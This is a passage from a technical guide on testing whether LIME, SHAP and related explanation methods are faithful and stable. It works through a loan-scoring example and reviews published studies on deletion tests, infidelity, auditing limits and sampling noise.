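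Koriche and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on 16 datasets, explaining ten instances from each with five coefficients and σ = 1. LIME's surrogate did not match f(x) in any of the 160 cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 to 0.783 across datasets. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap was more than 1, so the surrogate's output had the wrong sign unless it erred away from zero, and the explanation may well have been for the opposite decision.

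| Dataset | Fit error, exact method | Fit error, LIME | Relevance error, exact method | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |

The exact method searches for the five coefficients with the lowest fit error among those that match f(x), but on large datasets such as Nomao it usually ran out of time before proving it had found them. LIME had the lower fit error on most datasets because it could also choose surrogates that don't match f(x). Its advantage grew with the amount by which its surrogate missed f(x) (the correlation was 0.92). LIME's relevance error was higher than the exact method's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. On a dataset with 1,652 features, LIME's relevance error was 5.22 times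 its fit error, above the maximum ratio of 4.8 for an explanation covered by the guarantee.

With only ten instances per dataset, the individual figures are uncertain. For example, LIME's 0.043 on Credit Approval has a standard deviation of 0.047. The direction of the difference is much better supported because it was the same on 15 datasets. Larger samples didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

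Forcing a surrogate to match f(x) makes its fit worse elsewhere. For x² with s = 2, the best-fitting line that passes through the curve at x = 1 still has a slope of 2. The gap at x = 1 falls from 4 to 0, but R² falls from 0.33 to 0. An officer explaining one applicant's score needs the match at x, while someone predicting the scores of similar applicants may prefer the smaller average error.

### Precision and coverage of a rule

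For a rule such as "no job, therefore refused", the tester checks precision and coverage instead of local fit. Precision is how often f gives the applicant's decision when the rule's condition is met, and coverage is how often the condition is met.

A rule's precision and coverage both depend on the weights of the samples. Of the eight loan applicants, four have no job, and f refuses three of them. If all eight applicants have equal weight, the rule that applicants without a job are refused has a precision of 75% and a coverage of 50%. With LIME's weights, the precision is 96% and the coverage 80%, because the one jobless applicant f accepts differs in both age and amount from the applicant being explained and so has little weight. The rule would pass the 95% precision threshold that *Anchors* uses if the samples had LIME's weights, but not if they had equal weights.

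Anyone reporting a rule's precision also has to report its coverage. Koriche and colleagues point out that a rule can always reach 100% precision by listing every feature of the applicant, but it then covers nobody else. The number of samples matters too, because even if f refuses all 100 samples that satisfy a rule, the tester can be 95% confident only that the precision is at least 97%.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, separate two questions about explanations of decisions. They write e(x) for the explanation that x receives, and x′ for another input from the population to which the lender applies the model:

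- sufficiency = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also holds for x′
- consistency = the probability that f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ receives the same explanation as x

Suppose 100 applicants have no job and the lender refuses 90 of them. The rule "no job" then has a sufficiency of 90%, which is its precision among real applicants. If the tool gave that rule as the explanation for only 60 of the 100, all of whom were refused, and gave different rules for the others, the rule's consistency is 100%. An officer who reads the rule will probably apply it to anyone without a job, so sufficiency is more relevant.

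Both measures depend on the population, so the tester has to recompute them when the lender starts using the model elsewhere. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal classifier whose explanation ignores marsupials, which might be acceptable in North America but not in Australia.

They also prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent and that LIME is not. SHAP's attributions always add up to f(x) minus the same constant, so two applicants with identical attributions must have the same score. But this is weak evidence for SHAP. A method that credited the entire difference to age for every applicant would also be perfectly consistent, because its attributions would add up in the same way. The tester also learns little from consistency when almost nobody shares an explanation, as with long lists of decimals. Sufficiency is hard to apply to either method, because a list of attributions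 doesn't specify which other applicants it covers.

### When the tester cannot query the model

All the checks so far require the tester to choose inputs and see f's outputs. An association of applicants may have only the decisions and explanations that the lender sent its members. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) examines how many such records an auditor needs to check the explanations.

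In their set-up, each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple classifier that is supposed to match f there. The auditor measures how often the classifier's decision differs from f's for other people in the region. An explanation fails if this error rate is above a chosen threshold γ, and the auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations that fail.

The difficulty is finding other people in the region. If it contains 1% of the population, 5,000 records will include about 50 of them. If it contains one person in 100,000, the same records will probably include nobody but the applicant, and the lender could have made the explanation up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. They also describe an auditing method that needs at most about

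1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

records, leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ε₁ is the relative error allowed in the threshold and ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share. With λ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and both errors at 0.1, this comes to about a million.

The lower limit on the number of records is a worst-case result. Any auditing method with too few records gives the wrong answer at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations. Other explanations may be easier to check. The proof assumes a yes-or-no decision, records drawn independently at random, error tolerances below 1/48 and an even smaller λ. It also assumes that, at every point, at least one feature has no chance of taking exactly the same value again, as with a precisely measured weight. The result does not cover Shapley values because they come with no region in which to test them.

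The size of the regions in practice is less certain. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population that lies on three concentric spheres, where f gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 12 features, that is one person in 177,147. They expect explanations of images to have tiny regions too, but they argue this from published examples without measuring it.

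Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an outside group that sees only decisions and explanations often cannot check the explanations, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Checking is easier when the table has few features and the rules are broad. If a rule covers 10% of applicants, 1,000 records contain about 100 people who satisfy it, enough to notice a precision of 70% where the lender claims 95%. A tester who can query f has no shortage of records, because they can generate as many realistic applicants in the region as the budget allows. With 1,000 of them and a true error rate of 10%, the estimate will usually be within two percentage points. Even then, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low error rate as necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation, because a lender could still choose accurate explanations that mislead people in other ways.

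## Does the model respond when the named features change?

A surrogate can reproduce the black box's outputs and still give weight to the wrong features. In an earlier example, the surrogate ½x₁ + ½x₂ had an R² of 0.975 on realistic samples, although f used only x₁. To find out whether f depends on the features an explanation names, the tester has to change those features and query f again. This test doesn't use the surrogate, so it works for any method that ranks features.

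### Deletion and insertion

The study of scanned documents used two tests of this kind, deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for images in *RISE* (2018). Deletion removes pixels from the image in steps, and insertion restores them to a blank or blurred version. Both tests record the probability of the predicted class after each step, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) adapts both tests to tabular data, where removing a feature means replacing it with a reference value.

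LIME and KernelSHAP both rank the loan applicant's missing job first, the amount second and age third. With only three features, we can compare that order with every alternative:

| Order of replacement | Scores from f | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| job, amount, age | 0.90, 0.55, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.467 |
| amount, job, age | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.483 |
| job, age, amount | 0.90, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.500 |
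| amount, age, job | 0.90, 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.533 |
| age, job, amount | 0.90, 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.550 |
| age, amount, job | 0.90, 0.70, 0.45, 0.20 | 0.567 |

The explanation's order has the smallest area, but a random order would match it one time in six, so this is weak evidence. With ten features there are 3.6 million orders, so the tester can draw 999 at random and require the explanation's order to have a smaller area than 95% of them.

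An area of 0.467 means little without such a comparison. Hama and colleagues measure areas relative to the straight line joining the first and last scores, and the area under that line here is 0.55. If the features act separately, random orders also average 0.55. The loan features reinforce one another, so random orders average 0.517, and a meaningless ranking would on average look slightly better than the line. Subtracting the area for the explanation's order from the area for the reverse order avoids this problem, because the difference averages zero over random orders however the features interact. For the applicant, this difference is 0.10.

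Insertion in the order job, amount, age gives 0.20, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, which are the scores from the reverse deletion in the opposite order. If both tests use the same reference values, running deletion in both directions makes insertion unnecessary. The reference values can differ, as in *RISE*, where insertion starts from a blurred picture and deletion ends in a plain one.

In tabular data, some features raise the score and others lower it. The tester should rank them by signed attribution, because replacing both kinds together makes the changes cancel. Hama and colleagues also show that when features interact, ordering them by their Shapley values doesn't always give the best deletion curve, so another ranking can score better on this test than exact Shapley values.

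### Infidelity

Deletion tests only the order of the features. To test the sizes of the attributions as well, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure called infidelity:

E[ (IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

I is the change to the input and Φ is the list of attributions, treated as slopes, so IᵀΦ is the change in output that the explanation predicts. The rest of the inner bracket is the actual change in f's output. For KernelSHAP, and for LIME with yes-or-no features, the predicted change is the sum of the attributions of the replaced features.

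If the tester replaces the applicant's missing job, KernelSHAP predicts a fall of 0.30 and LIME a fall of 0.33, and the score falls by 0.35. The average squared errors depend on which replacements the tester tries:

| Replacements | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.0004 | 0.0025 |
| Every combination, equally often | 0.0014 | 0.0021 |
| All three features at once | 0.0081 | 0 |

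Both methods do well, since an explanation that assigned zero to every feature would score 0.222 in the middle row. LIME does better in the first comparison, and KernelSHAP does better in the last, where its error is zero by construction.

Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. If the test makes tiny changes to single features, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the list of f's slopes at x. If it removes whole features one at a time, the best explanation is the list of resulting drops in f. If it removes features according to the Shapley weights, the best explanation is the Shapley values. The choice of replacements therefore partly determines which explanation scores best, so the replacements should match the claim someone wants to make.

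### Replacement values and redundant features

Whether an explanation passes can also depend on the replacement value. Suppose a hospital's model adds 0.1 to a patient's risk score for each unit their blood sugar is above or below 5, and one patient's level is 9. Replacing 9 with an average of 5 lowers the score by 0.4. Replacing it with 0, a common default, raises the score by 0.1, because the model treats 0 as dangerously low.

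Images have similar problems. Blacking out pixels can't show the importance of pixels that were already black, and blurring may leave enough detail for the network to recognise the object. The tester should therefore repeat the test with a second reasonable replacement and check that the altered inputs are realistic.

Redundant features cause a different problem. Let f = max(x₁, x₂), with both features equal to 1 and reference values of 0. Replacing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is still there. A tester who makes only single replacements would conclude that f uses neither. Two other functions have the same Shapley values at this point but respond quite differently:

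| f | Shapley values | Fall if one feature goes | Fall if both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | ½ and ½ | 0 | 1 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | ½ and ½ | ½ | 1 |
| x₁ · x₂ | ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 |

Replacing features in pairs exposes the redundancy. Insertion does too, because restoring either feature of the maximum brings back the full output. If a deletion test fails, the tester should try one of these tests before concluding that the explanation is wrong.

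An older test from 2019, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), avoids querying a model on inputs unlike its training data. It removes information from the training data in order of importance and retrains the model. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. The retraining takes a lot of computation, as Hama and colleagues point out, and an outsider can't retrain the lender's model. ROAR also tests a new model rather than the one that refused the applicant. If two columns carry the same information, the new model can use the second column and stay accurate even though the original relied entirely on the first.

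### A score that stayed at 0.62

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that predict the severity of malnutrition in the regions of Madagascar. The data had 83 features and 253 records. For 30 test records, they replaced the k highest-ranked features with their averages and computed (leaving out a tiny constant)

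Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k replaced)| / |f(x)|

One of the models was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. With SHAP's ranking, the model's average score was 0.620 whether 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features were replaced. With LIME's ranking, it fell from 0.622 to 0.620.

By the formula, a high score is a sign that the top features don't matter, since a score of 1 means that replacing them changed nothing. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret it the opposite way. A score of 0.62 is an average change of 38%. The flat curve therefore means that the first three replacements produced all of the average change and the next 79 added nothing to it. A good ranking would produce this curve if the model relied on only a few features.

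They attribute the flat curve to overconfidence, but a model too confident to respond would score close to 1. The average could also hide large differences between records, since it would be 0.62 if 62% of them didn't change at all and the other 38% lost their whole score. The audit doesn't include the obvious control, which is to replace three random features or the three lowest-ranked. If the score stayed near 1, the ranking would have found what the model uses, but if it fell to 0.62 again, the ranking would have shown nothing.

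The audit reads the scale backwards, and this affects its conclusions. For a neural network, replacing SHAP's top three features changed the prediction by 16.1%, while replacing LIME's changed it by only 1.6%, yet the audit treats LIME as more faithful. It averages Fₖ with a stability score to get a "Trust Score" of 0.812 for LIME and 0.729 for SHAP. Using 1 − Fₖ instead gives about 0.43 for LIME and 0.47 for SHAP, which puts SHAP ahead.

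### Tests with a known answer

Another approach is to run the explainer on a model whose workings the tester can read. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, trained a decision tree on each of six datasets and explained its predictions with LIME and SHAP. They took the features on the path that each record followed through the tree as the right answer. Recall is the share of those features that the explanation ranked highly, and precision is the share of the explanation's top features that were on the path. These are the results for four of the datasets:

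| Dataset | Features | Recall, LIME | Recall, SHAP | Recall from random picks | Precision, LIME | Precision, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.63 | 0.894 | 0.972 |
| Bike sharing | 12 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 0.67 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.17 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adult income | 104 | 0.756 | 0.992 | 0.16 | 0.958 | 0.850 |

The values in the random column depend on how many features they counted as highly ranked. This number was the length of the tree's longest path, or two-thirds of the features if the dataset had fewer features than that. A recall of 0.80 on the bike data is therefore not much better than guessing, while 0.76 on the income data is far better than guessing.

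Velmurugan and colleagues got SHAP's 0.992 using TreeSHAP, a version that uses the tree's structure, but someone who can only query the model has to use KernelSHAP. The path is also an imperfect standard for judging explanations. Changing one feature can send a record down a branch that tests a feature missing from its original path, so that feature's Shapley value may rightly be nonzero.

They also altered the top features and measured how much the prediction changed. For every model that predicted a number, the prediction stayed exactly the same with both explainers, even when they moved values just outside the range that the explanation treated as relevant. They think the alterations were too small to move a record to a different endpoint of the tree. But the house-price tree had 344 endpoints for 354 training houses, so it is surprising that no prediction changed, and a programming error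 would produce the same result. Before using a test like this, the tester should confirm that changes of the chosen size can affect f's prediction.

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives a clearer answer. The tester adds a meaningless column that reveals the outcome, such as a branch code, and trains a model on the data. The tester then changes the code and queries the model to confirm that the model uses it. A working explainer should rank the code at or near the top. Hama and colleagues describe an image version, in which researchers made the backgrounds of training pictures depend on the labels.

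An outsider can do this only with a stand-in for the lender's model. Velmurugan and colleagues point out that an explainer that works on a simple model may not work on a complex one. Failure is more informative, because an explainer that misses an obvious shortcut in a small model is unlikely to do better on a large one.

### Testing relations when the answer is unknown

Software engineers use metamorphic tests when they don't know the correct output but do know how outputs should relate to one another. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, applied five such relations to SHAP and LIME. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for Californian house prices and 27 for wine quality. They then shifted features by a fixed amount and counted how often each relation failed:

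| Expected relation | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked feature moves f more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Two models with the same top feature move in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Two models with different top features each respond more to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| A feature with almost no attribution has no noticeable effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
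| The two largest attributions are in proportion to f's responses | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

A random ranking would satisfy the first relation about half the time, so failing it in a quarter of cases on the wine data is poor. The last row shows that the sizes were often wrong, even where the ranking was mostly right. This matters to an officer who wants to write that the missing job added "about 0.3".

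The test itself may cause some of SHAP's failures. It shifts every feature by the same amount, which measures something like a slope, and a Shapley value can be zero even where the slope is steep. Spieker and colleagues accept that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explainer is wrong, and treat it as a reason to investigate.

### What a Shapley value can't reveal about nearby changes

Suppose the loan amount has an attribution of +0.25 in two lenders' models when an applicant asks for 10,000 and the reference amount is 4,000. In model A, the score rises steadily with the amount. In model B, it rises by 0.35 between 4,000 and 8,000, then falls by 0.10 between 8,000 and 10,000. If the applicant asks for 9,000 instead, the score falls by about 0.04 in model A and rises by 0.05 in model B. The attribution is the same in both models because it depends on the scores at 4,000 and 10,000,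 not on the slope near 10,000.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can happen for any behaviour near the applicant. Their theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to f(x) minus the average reference output.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If f is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each attribution depends only on that feature's own function.
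- Some reference values lie outside the range the tester is asking about, as 4,000 does here.
- The model comes from a class flexible enough to bend in straight pieces outside that range, as neural networks can.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet the first two conditions. The proof assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values.

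Now take any rule for inferring f's behaviour from an attribution, such as "a positive attribution means that lowering the amount lowers the score". Its sensitivity is how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

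and a coin toss does as well. The proof works like the example. It fixes f near the applicant and bends it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but it is narrower than that. It covers only complete and linear methods, so it doesn't apply to LIME, and it doesn't make the Shapley values wrong as shares of a difference.

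It is also a worst-case result, and trained models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets. They used the explanations to predict whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether changing the feature would make the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, with samples concentrated around the instance, sometimes did much better but often failed too. On three image datasets, every method was close to guessing.

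Their alternative is to query f directly. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and the tester wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by 1%. With ten features changing together, about 20,000 random queries detect such an effect at least 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. By the same formula, one feature needs only five queries (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92). The assumption fails for decision trees, whose output jumps, so they need more queries. For a single number in a loan application, querying f still takes less computation and is more reliable than interpreting an attribution.

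### When the measures disagree

Different measures of faithfulness can favour different explainers on the same predictions. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which simply replaces one feature at a time and reports the change. They used 32 datasets and three types of model, and grouped the results into ten bands by the models' accuracy. One measure, the Faithfulness Estimate, is highest when the attributions line up with the changes in f. The other, Selectivity, is a deletion test in which lower is better. The table shows the range of the ten band averages, for records that all three models classified correctly:

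| Measure | LIME | KernelSHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |

KernelSHAP beats LIME in all ten bands on the Faithfulness Estimate, but LIME is slightly ahead in eight of the ten on Selectivity. Feature ablation leads on the Faithfulness Estimate mostly because, as Pereira and colleagues note, the method and the measure both change features and record the effect.

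LIME's low scores may partly reflect its settings, because 200 samples and a kernel width of 0.1 leave very few effective samples in a table with dozens of features. Yeh and colleagues also recommend comparing slopes, such as LIME's coefficients, separately from shares.

Results on images conflict in the same way. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), LIME had a better insertion score on 100 ImageNet photographs than layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that needs access to the network's internals (0.34 against 0.28). LIME did worse on deletion, where lower is better (0.051 against 0.014).

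*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests one reason is that insertion favours coarse importance maps, while deletion favours sharp ones. The paper prefers deletion because the early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. That is a good argument for using deletion to study what happens near the input, but not to test whether a few features are enough to produce the prediction.

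The choice of measure therefore has to follow from the claim. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, distinguish between asking whether the prediction needs any features beyond those named and asking whether it could stand without a particular one. For the loan applicant, each claim that the officer might make has its own test:

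| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The missing job and the amount are the two main reasons | Replace each pair of features | The score falls by 0.60 for this pair, and by 0.50 and 0.45 for the others |
| Those two reasons are enough for a refusal | Keep them and replace age | 0.70, still a refusal |
| The missing job added about 0.3 | Replace it alone and along with other features | It accounts for 0.25 to 0.35 |
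| Finding a job as a clerk would get the applicant a loan | Submit the changed application | 0.55, still a refusal |

The first three claims pass and the last fails, although they all concern the same explanation. (Amparore and colleagues' prescriptivity score tests advice like the last claim.)

When a claim fails, the tester should replace related features together, then try a second set of reference values. If the ranking still does no better than random orders, the officer should drop the ranking and report only the changes the tester observed in f.

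## Does the explanation hold under repetition and small input changes?

An explanation can pass all the earlier tests on one run and fail them on the next, because LIME and, for larger tables, KernelSHAP use random samples. Changing the input, the settings or the model can also change the explanation, and *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) tests robustness to these three kinds of change separately. The tester should measure run-to-run variation first. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an explanation changed because the applicant's age did or because LIME drew different samples.

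### Rerunning the explanation

Suppose that with unlimited samples, LIME's coefficients would be 0.30 for the missing job and 0.28 for the loan amount. With 200 samples, each estimate has a standard error of 0.02, and the errors are independent. The gap between the estimates is then 0.02 on average, with a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028. The average gap is only 0.71 standard errors, so the loan amount outranks the missing job in about 24% of runs. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors and reduce this to about 8%.

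Two runs will miss the problem 64% of the time, because they will agree on the order (0.76² + 0.24²). Twenty runs will almost certainly reveal it, because the chance that all of them put the job first is 0.4%. If all twenty agree, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of runs would reverse the order.

For each feature, the tester should report the average attribution, its standard deviation across runs, and how often its sign changed. For the explanation as a whole, the usual measures are top-k overlap and rank correlation. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use cosine similarity instead, averaged over all pairs of runs. It compares the relative sizes of the attributions and ignores their overall scale. Each of these can miss a serious fault. Suppose the first run gives 0.30 for the job, 0.28 for the amount and 0.10 for age, and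 compare it with three possible second runs, ranking features by size regardless of sign:

| Second run (job, amount, age) | Top-2 overlap | Rank correlation | Cosine similarity | Largest change | Sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28, 0.30, 0.10 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.56, 0.20 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.28, −0.10 | 100% | 1 | 0.888 | 0.20 | 1 |

Rank correlation becomes less useful with more features. Swapping the top two of 12 features still gives a correlation of 0.993, the same as swapping the bottom two. Reversing the order of the last four, which the loan officer may never see, gives a lower correlation of 0.930.

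*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) measures the stability of repeated runs in two ways. The Variables Stability Index measures how consistently the runs choose the same features, and the Coefficients Stability Index measures how consistently a feature gets statistically equal coefficients. Both range from 0 to 1 (*OptiLIME*, 2020), and an explanation can score well on one and badly on the other. A high score for the coefficients doesn't prove that they are precise, because when each run uses few samples, the margins of error are wide and two quite different coefficients may count as equal.

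If the lender doesn't allow enough queries for 20 runs, the tester can estimate the noise from a single run by bootstrapping. If that run used 5,000 samples, the tester draws 5,000 with replacement from the saved ones, refits the surrogate, and repeats this a few hundred times. The spread of the coefficients is a fair estimate of the spread across runs, though it is less reliable if a few samples have nearly all the weight. The tester has to repeat the bootstrap for each applicant, because *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) traces LIME's uncertainty partly to differences between instances.

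KernelSHAP has a second source of noise if its background rows are chosen at random. If f's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 among customers, the average score over 40 background rows has a standard error of about 0.03. Reruns with the same 40 rows don't measure this noise, so some reruns should use new rows.

### More samples, or better ones

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a 500-tree forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 samples and chose five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied between runs. The simplest fix is to draw more samples, but it's hard to know in advance how many are enough.

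S-LIME decides this during the run. The version of the Lasso that it uses adds one feature at a time, choosing the one that correlates best with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. At each step, S-LIME takes the two best candidates and estimates whether a new run would choose the same one. Let d be the gap between their correlations and s the standard error of that gap. Both runs are noisy, so the standard error of the difference between their gaps is √2 · s, and S-LIME continues only if

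d > 1.645 · √2 · s

which limits the estimated chance of a reversal to 5%. If the gap is too small, S-LIME starts again with a larger sample:

new size = old size × (1.645 · √2 · s / d)²

If we treat the coefficients 0.30 and 0.28 as the two correlations, then d is 0.02, s is 0.028, and S-LIME raises the number of samples from 200 to about 2,200. At that size, about 1% of runs would give the wrong order. The calculation relies on the first run's gap, which is noisy. If that gap were 0.04, S-LIME would use only 540 samples, although it would test the gap again afterwards.

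If two features matter equally, no number of samples will separate them, so Zhou and colleagues cap the number of samples. When S-LIME reaches the cap, the officer should report the two features as tied. S-LIME tests only which features the Lasso chooses and in what order, so their coefficients may still be too imprecise for a claim such as "about 0.3".

BayesLIME, from Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, deals with the coefficients directly. It treats the surrogate's errors as random and computes a range for each coefficient that contains the value with, say, 95% probability. BayesSHAP does the same for KernelSHAP. After a small first batch of samples, the method estimates how many more it needs:

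extra samples = 4v / [ π̄ · (W / 1.96)² ] − S

S is the size of the first batch, v is the surrogate's average weighted squared error, π̄ is the average weight and W is the required precision. With S = 200, v = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.02, as in the example above. For W = 0.02, the formula gives 568 more samples. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the range, but it is actually the distance from the coefficient to either end. Making the whole range 0.02 wide would take about four times as many samples in total.

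With 768 samples, the range is roughly 0.28 to 0.32 for the job and 0.26 to 0.30 for the amount. Even with ranges this narrow, a new run would reverse the order of the two features about 8% of the time.

BayesLIME's ranges cover only sampling error. For the curve x³ − x at LIME's default kernel width, more samples would narrow the range around +0.08, although the true slope at the instance is −1. The ranges can also be too narrow, because BayesLIME assumes that the surrogate's errors grow as the weights fall. If the errors are about the same size everywhere and the effective sample size is a quarter of the actual one, the ranges are only about half as wide as they should be. Comparing the ranges with the spread over 20 real runs would reveal this shortfall.

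Slack and colleagues report that their explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP. The improvement presumably comes from using more samples or choosing them better. It can't come from the ranges, because BayesLIME's coefficients equal LIME's when both use the same samples. One of their techniques, which queries f where the surrogate is least certain, reached the required precision up to twice as fast.

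How many samples LIME needs also depends on the number of features, d, and the kernel width, σ. For yes-or-no features, *GLIME* (2023) proves that a number proportional to d⁵ · 2⁴ᵈ · exp(4/σ²) is enough, omitting a logarithmic factor and the dependence on the required accuracy. Going from 10 features to 11 multiplies this number by about 26, and halving σ from 1 to ½ multiplies it by about 160,000. This is a worst-case guarantee, and LIME will usually need far fewer samples, but the bound is another reason to draw samples close to the instance.

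Green LIME, a method by Stadler and colleagues, chooses the sample positions that minimise the joint error of the coefficients at a given kernel width. With one feature, there are two such positions, equally far from the instance on either side, and the method puts a small cluster of samples around each. Stadler and colleagues tested it on a curve with one feature, explaining 11 instances 100 times each with 10 samples per run. Its average squared error was lower than LIME's for 10 of the 11 instances.

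We can also work out from their results how often LIME got the direction of the slope wrong. With one feature, the surrogate is a straight line, and its correlation with f depends only on whether the line rises or falls. At one instance, the average correlation was 0.951 for Green LIME and 0.761 for LIME. If Green LIME always got the direction right, LIME must have got it wrong in 10 of its 100 runs. At the worst instance, where the averages were 0.959 and 0.393, it was wrong in about 30 runs.

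Ten samples are very few, and at that worst instance the kernel width was only 0.01, so these error rates don't apply to LIME with 5,000 samples. Green LIME also assumes that the kernel width is right. Part of its stability comes from always querying f in nearly the same places. If f has a narrow spike in one of them, every run will include it and produce the same wrong slope.

Fixing the random seed also makes the runs agree, but with 200 samples, about 24% of seeds put the amount ahead of the job. A lender who uses one of those seeds will get the wrong order every time, and so will an auditor who uses the same seed to check the lender's work.

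### Small changes to the input

After measuring the noise, the tester changes the input slightly and explains it again. Two applicants who differ only in age, one 22 and the other 23, should normally get similar explanations.

The changes have to be realistic, for the same reasons that LIME's samples do. Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, studied a network that predicts frost in Poland from eight weather features. They made 100 variations of each record by moving it about 5% of the way towards a typical real record from a nearby cluster. They discarded any variations that changed the predicted class, then averaged the rank correlation between the original explanation and those of the remaining variations. For frost days, which made up 1% of the data, the averages ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 across four explanation methods.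 Explanations looked less stable when the changes were random noise, especially for frost days. The four methods all need access to the network's internals, so the figures don't apply to LIME or KernelSHAP, but the same way of making variations can be used to test them.

Moving the loan applicant 5% of the way towards a 26-year-old who asked for 8,000 changes the amount from 10,000 to 9,900 but, after rounding, leaves the age at 22. The tester needs a larger step to test age. A missing job can't change by 5%, so the tester should leave it alone or replace it in only a few variations. If the question is whether the reasons for a refusal are stable, it makes sense to discard variations that change the decision. Close to the decision threshold, this can remove many variations, so the tester should report how many they discarded.

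Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the best-known measure, the local Lipschitz estimate. It is the largest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

for any x′ within a small distance of x, where e(x) is the list of attributions and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as an arrow. They compared LIME and SHAP on two classifiers with two features each. The explanations were stable for the linear classifier but varied a lot within small regions for a neural network.

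Dividing by the distance between inputs magnifies run-to-run noise. If noise alone makes two explanations differ by 0.03, the ratio is 3 for inputs that are 0.01 apart and 30 for inputs that are 0.001 apart. The tester can reduce the noise by averaging several runs at each input. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.02 in a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 0.028. Averaging 20 runs at each input reduces that to 0.006.

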